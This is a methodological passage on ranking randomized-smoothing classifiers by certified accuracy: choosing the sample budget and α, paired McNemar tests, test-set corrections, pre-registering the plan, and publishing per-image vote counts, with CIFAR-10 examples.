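3. Spend the remaining computation on more inputs.
4. Write down N, α, the images and the tests before running any model.
5. Compare the models image by image with a paired test.
6. Report certified accuracy at several radii, and publish the vote counts so that others can check the order at other budgets.

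### Decide what the ranking is for

Some users require every certified input to reach a set radius, so the only score that matters to them is certified accuracy at that radius. Seferis and colleagues have this setting in mind when they discuss driving systems, where engineers need new certificates each time they update the network.

Their formula for the lost radius also shows when more samples won't bring an input up to the required radius. Suppose an input gets 900 of 1,000 votes at σ = 0.5. Its certified radius is 0.56, and unlimited sampling would raise it to about 0.64. If the required radius is 0.8, a larger budget would almost certainly not be enough to certify this input.

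The application should determine the radius. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius of 2 means little on its own, because that distance might cover all the other samples in one dataset and none in another. An evaluator can put the radius in context by comparing it with the distances between test images of different classes.

If a range of radii matters, the evaluator can average certified accuracy over that range, which is the same as calculating the average certified radius (ACR) with every radius capped at the top of the range. The cap can change the ranking considerably. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the method that Sun and colleagues built to exploit ACR has the highest ACR of the seven they compare. Interpolating between their published scores with a cap of 1.0 puts it fifth at 0.495, with CAT-RS first at 0.506 and Consistency second at 0.502, although the methods in third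 to fifth place are within 0.003 of one another. A cap well below the radius ceiling also makes the score much less sensitive to N.

For a deployed system that takes few votes per prediction, the evaluator should rank models at a correspondingly larger radius, as described earlier, and give each model the same computing time per prediction. Certification can still use a large N because it happens before deployment.

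### Choose N from the radius and the gap

Sampling shortens each certified radius, so a model's certified accuracy at r is roughly what it would have been at a slightly larger radius with unlimited samples. The loss in certified accuracy is therefore about

(lost radius at r) × (slope of the certified accuracy curve at r).

At the same noise level, both models lose the same radius, so only a difference in slope can change the gap between them.

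Take an evaluator who wants to rank training methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, for radii up to 1.0, and to detect gaps of one percentage point. A radius of 1.0 is 2σ, so about 300 unanimous votes are enough to certify it. The loss formula gives a lost radius of 4.27/√N. In Sun and colleagues' results, certified accuracy near this radius falls by 36 points per unit of radius for Gaussian training, the steepest of the seven methods, and by 21 for their own method, the flattest. The gap between any two of the methods can therefore shift by at most about 16 points times the lost radius:

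| Sample budget (N) | Lost radius at 1.0 | Largest shift between two methods (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.135 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.7 |
| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.2 |

Using 20,000 samples distorts any gap between methods by less than half a point, when the evaluator wants to detect a gap of one point. This is a cautious choice, since methods with similar scores usually have similar slopes. For CAT-RS and Sun and colleagues' method, 10,000 samples would shift the gap by only about 0.14 points. If no published curves exist, the evaluator can estimate the slopes from a pilot run on a few hundred separate images.

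Extending the range to 1.75, or 3.5σ, requires many more samples. An image needs about 30,000 unanimous votes to be certified at that radius. With 100,000 samples, it can have at most nine votes for other classes, a share that corresponds to a true radius of about 1.87. The lost radius is therefore about 0.12, nine times the loss at 1.0. An evaluator who does not need such radii should leave them out.

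### More inputs or more samples?

The total cost is the number of inputs multiplied by the number of samples per input. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, certifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 10,100 samples each took 7,562 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4070 Ti graphics card. At that speed, 50 million forward passes take about an hour. The next table shows three ways to divide them:

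| Images × samples | Standard error of one score (points) | Standard error of a paired difference (points) | Most accuracy lost to finite N (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 100,000 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 × 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 × 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.4 |

The first standard error is √(0.25/m) for m images, its largest possible value, which occurs at a score of 50 per cent. The paired figure assumes that 12 per cent of images are certified by exactly one of the two models. The last column is the earlier bound z_α/√N for evenly spread p_A.

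These errors affect a ranking differently. The choice of images can favour either model, whereas a finite N lowers both scores, and much of that loss cancels in the difference between them. In the example at radius 1.0, using 10,000 samples shifts the gap by at most 0.7 points, although the bound on the loss in a single score is 3.1 points. Moving from 500 to 5,000 images cuts the standard error of the difference from 1.5 points to 0.5, so the second split is better for that ranking.

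More samples are the better choice in three cases:

- **The radius is close to 3σ or above.** At these radii, 10,000 samples leave little or no room for dissenting votes.
- **There are few images.** A medical dataset with 300 labelled scans leaves no other use for the computation.
- **Other people will need the p_A curve near p = 1.** A small budget cannot separate those inputs.

Comparing methods by average certified radius (ACR) requires both enough test images and enough certification samples per image (N). For Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, the published scores imply that certified radii have a standard deviation of about 0.57. An ACR of 0.562 measured on 500 images would have a standard error of 0.025. Using 5,000 images would reduce this to 0.008, but the ranking of methods could still depend on N.

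Standard errors apply only to images like those in the test set. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* also tested the same network, with the same budget, on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs in the same ten classes. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 39.2 to 24.0 per cent. No plausible change in N would have had so large an effect at that radius, which is 2σ for this network.

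### Compare models on the same images

Two models tested on the same images tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. McNemar's test uses this by ignoring every image on which both succeed or both fail. If the models are equally good, each remaining image is equally likely to favour either one.

Suppose models A and B produce these results on 5,000 images at one radius:

| | B certifies | B does not certify |
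|---|---|---|
| A certifies | 2,670 | 330 |
| A does not certify | 270 | 1,730 |

Model A scores 60.0 per cent and model B 58.8. The models disagree on 600 images, and A wins 330 of them. If a fair coin decided each disagreement, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6 per cent of the time, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. An evaluator who treated the two scores as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.98 points for the 1.2-point lead and wrongly conclude that there was no evidence of a difference. On 500 images with the same proportions, A would win 33 to 27, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

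By the same arithmetic, an evaluator needs about 9,400 images, nearly the whole CIFAR-10 test set, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of one percentage point. This assumes that the models disagree on 12 per cent of the images and that the test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Certifying that many images with 20,000 samples each takes about four hours per model on the graphics card mentioned above.

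*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* reports such a test for two ways of calculating certificates from the same votes. On 2,000 images at radius 0.2, the first method certified 829 and the second 725. The first certified every image that the second did, plus 104 more. If each of those 104 images had been equally likely to be certified by either method alone, the probability that the first would certify all of them is about 5 × 10⁻³². The paper treats this probability as secondary because the researchers certified every image in the dataset and did not have to generalise from a sample.

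McNemar's test compares two trained models, not the methods used to train them. Across Sun and colleagues' three training runs, the standard deviation of certified accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 points, depending on the radius and noise level. If another method varies as much, the difference between one run of each could have a standard deviation of up to 0.6 points from retraining alone. Comparing methods therefore requires training several models with each.

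An evaluator who tests many pairs at many radii will also find some differences by chance. Naming one radius in advance as the main comparison avoids most of this. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests corrects for all of the tests but makes small gaps harder to detect.

### α across the test set

At α = 0.001, 10,000 inputs can produce about ten false certificates, most of which will have a radius only slightly too large. The expected number at any one radius r is usually far below ten, because only inputs whose p_A lies just under the threshold for r have much chance of being falsely certified there.

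Cohen and colleagues derive their correction for a whole test set in three steps:

1. Divide the m test inputs into those that the smoothed classifier really gets right at radius r and those that it does not.
2. Each input in the second group receives a false certificate with probability at most α. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random numbers can exceed its mean, gives an upper bound on the number of false certificates that holds with probability 1 − ρ.
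3. Subtract this bound from the number of certificates. Since the size of the second group is unknown, assume in the error terms that it could contain all m inputs.

If the measured certified accuracy is a, the true value is then at least

[a − α − √(2α(1 − α)ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

With α = ρ = 0.001 and a score near 50 per cent, the correction subtracts about 1 percentage point for 500 images but only 0.3 for 5,000. Increasing N does not reduce it, which is another reason to prefer more images. The correction cannot change the order of two models tested on the same number of images with the same α, because a higher measured score always gives a higher corrected score.

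A stricter guarantee is that the whole test set contains no false certificate, except with probability 0.001. With 10,000 inputs, this requires α = 10⁻⁷ per input. At N = 100,000, the radius ceiling then falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, and the safety margin in the required vote share grows by about 70 per cent. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* takes this approach in one experiment, dividing a total error probability of 0.001 among 64,000 confidence bounds.

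A ranking does not need this stricter guarantee, but it does need the same total α for every model. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues split the usual 0.001 equally between the certificate for the class and the one for the noise level. This keeps the comparison with standard smoothing fair, and at N = 10,000 it lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

### Fix the plan before sampling

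Adding samples after a disappointing result can invalidate certificates. Even when every certificate is valid, if two p_A curves cross, an evaluator who sees the results at several budgets can pick the budget that favours a preferred model.

Writing the plan down first prevents this. For CIFAR-10.1, *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* specified the dataset version, random seeds, images to attack and statistical tests before running the model. It later applied a better formula to saved votes from another dataset, and describes that result as a reanalysis, not as independent confirmation.

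Picking the best noise level σ at each radius on the test images inflates the score, because the higher of two noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. If two noise levels truly perform equally well and their measured difference has a standard error of 1.5 points, as in the 500-image split above, the higher score will be about 0.6 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing σ on separate images. The same paper does this for a confidence threshold, selecting it on 1,000 images and confirming it on the other 9,000.

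### What should replace ACR?

If every model uses the same N and α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, with the best noise level chosen for each. They argue that a single σ would hide part of what a training method can do. This approach matches the task of a developer who first fixes a radius and then builds the best model for it. Researchers who train networks for exact certificates, which need no sampling, already report results this way.

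The main objection to a table of best scores is that perhaps no single system achieves every score in a row. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* provides an example. The best scores of an existing CIFAR-10 classifier are 57.0 per cent at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25, and 38.2 per cent at radius 0.75, with σ = 0.5. When Sun and colleagues used the same classifier in one system that chooses σ for each image, it certified 41.3 and 29.0 per cent at those radii. A table of best scores should therefore give the σ for each entry and also include the scores at every radius for each σ.

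If budgets vary, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the p_A curve, measured with a large N such as 100,000, so readers can convert it to their own budget.

This proposal is weak when curves cross, as most pairs do in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, because it doesn't establish which method is better. Ranking those methods still requires choosing a radius and a budget. The curves show how much the ranking depends on that choice, whereas the choice is only implicit in ACR.

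The curve also includes sampling error in the vote shares, for which Sun and colleagues offer no correction. With 100,000 samples, a share has a standard error of at most 0.16 points, which matters little except near p = 1. With 1,000 samples, the standard error can reach 1.6 points, which is enough to obscure where two curves cross.

Curves for different noise levels are not directly comparable. To compare two of them, a reader has to choose a sample budget and convert both to certified accuracy by radius.

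### Publish the vote counts

Vote counts for each input are more useful than a curve because they allow an exact calculation for any smaller budget. If an evaluator drew N independent noisy copies of an input, any n of them chosen at random are also independent copies. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement, gives the chance that these n copies contain enough votes for certification. Averaging this chance over all inputs gives an unbiased estimate of certified accuracy with n samples, provided that the guess for the top class comes from a separate sample. When n is smaller than N, this method does not need the missing correction for finite N.

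For example, certifying a radius of σ takes 8,526 votes out of 10,000, so an image with 8,600 qualifies. With 1,000 samples, it would need 877 votes. A random 1,000 of its 10,000 samples would include that many only about 5 or 6 per cent of the time, so the image counts as 0.05 or 0.06 of a certified image in the estimate.

An evaluator can use the counts to compare the rankings at N and N/10 samples without running the network again. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should report the change and give both results. If it stays the same, it could still differ at a larger budget, or between N/10 and N if the curves cross twice.

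*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* uses this kind of subsampling to compare two systems at the same number of forward passes. One system discards many noisy copies before they reach the network, so it used 94 million passes where standard smoothing used 220 million. Drawing random subsets of the saved votes reduced standard smoothing to 94 million as well. At radius 0.5, this lowered the number of images it certified from 529 to 522 out of 2,000, still well ahead of the other system's 381.

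The file of vote counts can be small. For CIFAR-10, it needs one row per image with the true class, the guessed class, and the votes for each of the ten classes in both samples. The evaluator should also state σ, N, α, the random seeds and the number of noisy copies drawn.

A ranking can depend on that last number. AuditVotes, a released defence, ignores every noisy copy on which the classifier's confidence is 0.9 or lower and takes a vote among the remaining copies. Its code calculated the lower confidence bound from only those remaining copies, which were about half of the total on average. The radius formula does not apply to the winning class's share of the remaining copies, because the number that remain can change when an adversary shifts the input.

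*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* re-certifies the released network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At radius 0.5 and N = 10,000, the original calculation gives 60.1 per cent. A valid calculation, which counts the discarded copies in N, gives 32.0 per cent, while the same network without the filter gets 39.2 per cent. The error therefore made the filtered network appear 21 points better than the unfiltered one when it was 7 points worse. In a separate attack on 128 CIFAR-10.1 images, the researchers confirmed 12 cases where the predicted class changed within the distance the original calculation would have certified.

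### What recent papers do

Recent papers follow parts of this procedure. Sun and colleagues use one budget for every method, report certified accuracy at up to 11 radii and release the data behind their p_A curves. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* also reports each fixed noise level in a separate row.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, from September 2026, goes furthest. It covers whole test sets, includes a paired test and releases a record for every image. But it studies one trained network at one noise level, so its results compare certificates and filters, not training methods.

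Other evaluation practices have changed less. Hedayatnia and colleagues still presented average certified radius (ACR) as a main result in 2025, and sample budgets in recent papers range from 200 to 100,000.

Cullen and colleagues criticise the field for rarely comparing the computing resources that certification methods use. They ask researchers to report the hardware, the computing time and how far the work can run in parallel. Parallelism matters for smoothing because the noisy copies can be processed independently, so ten graphics cards can finish in about a tenth of the time. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of total computation unless the report also gives the hardware and the number of forward passes.

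Cullen and colleagues' model for better comparisons is VNN-COMP, a competition for methods that verify neural networks. Its entrants share a codebase and a prescribed computing environment, but it does not cover randomised smoothing. A similar competition for smoothing would also have to fix N, α and the test images, and Cullen and colleagues offer no rule for choosing N.
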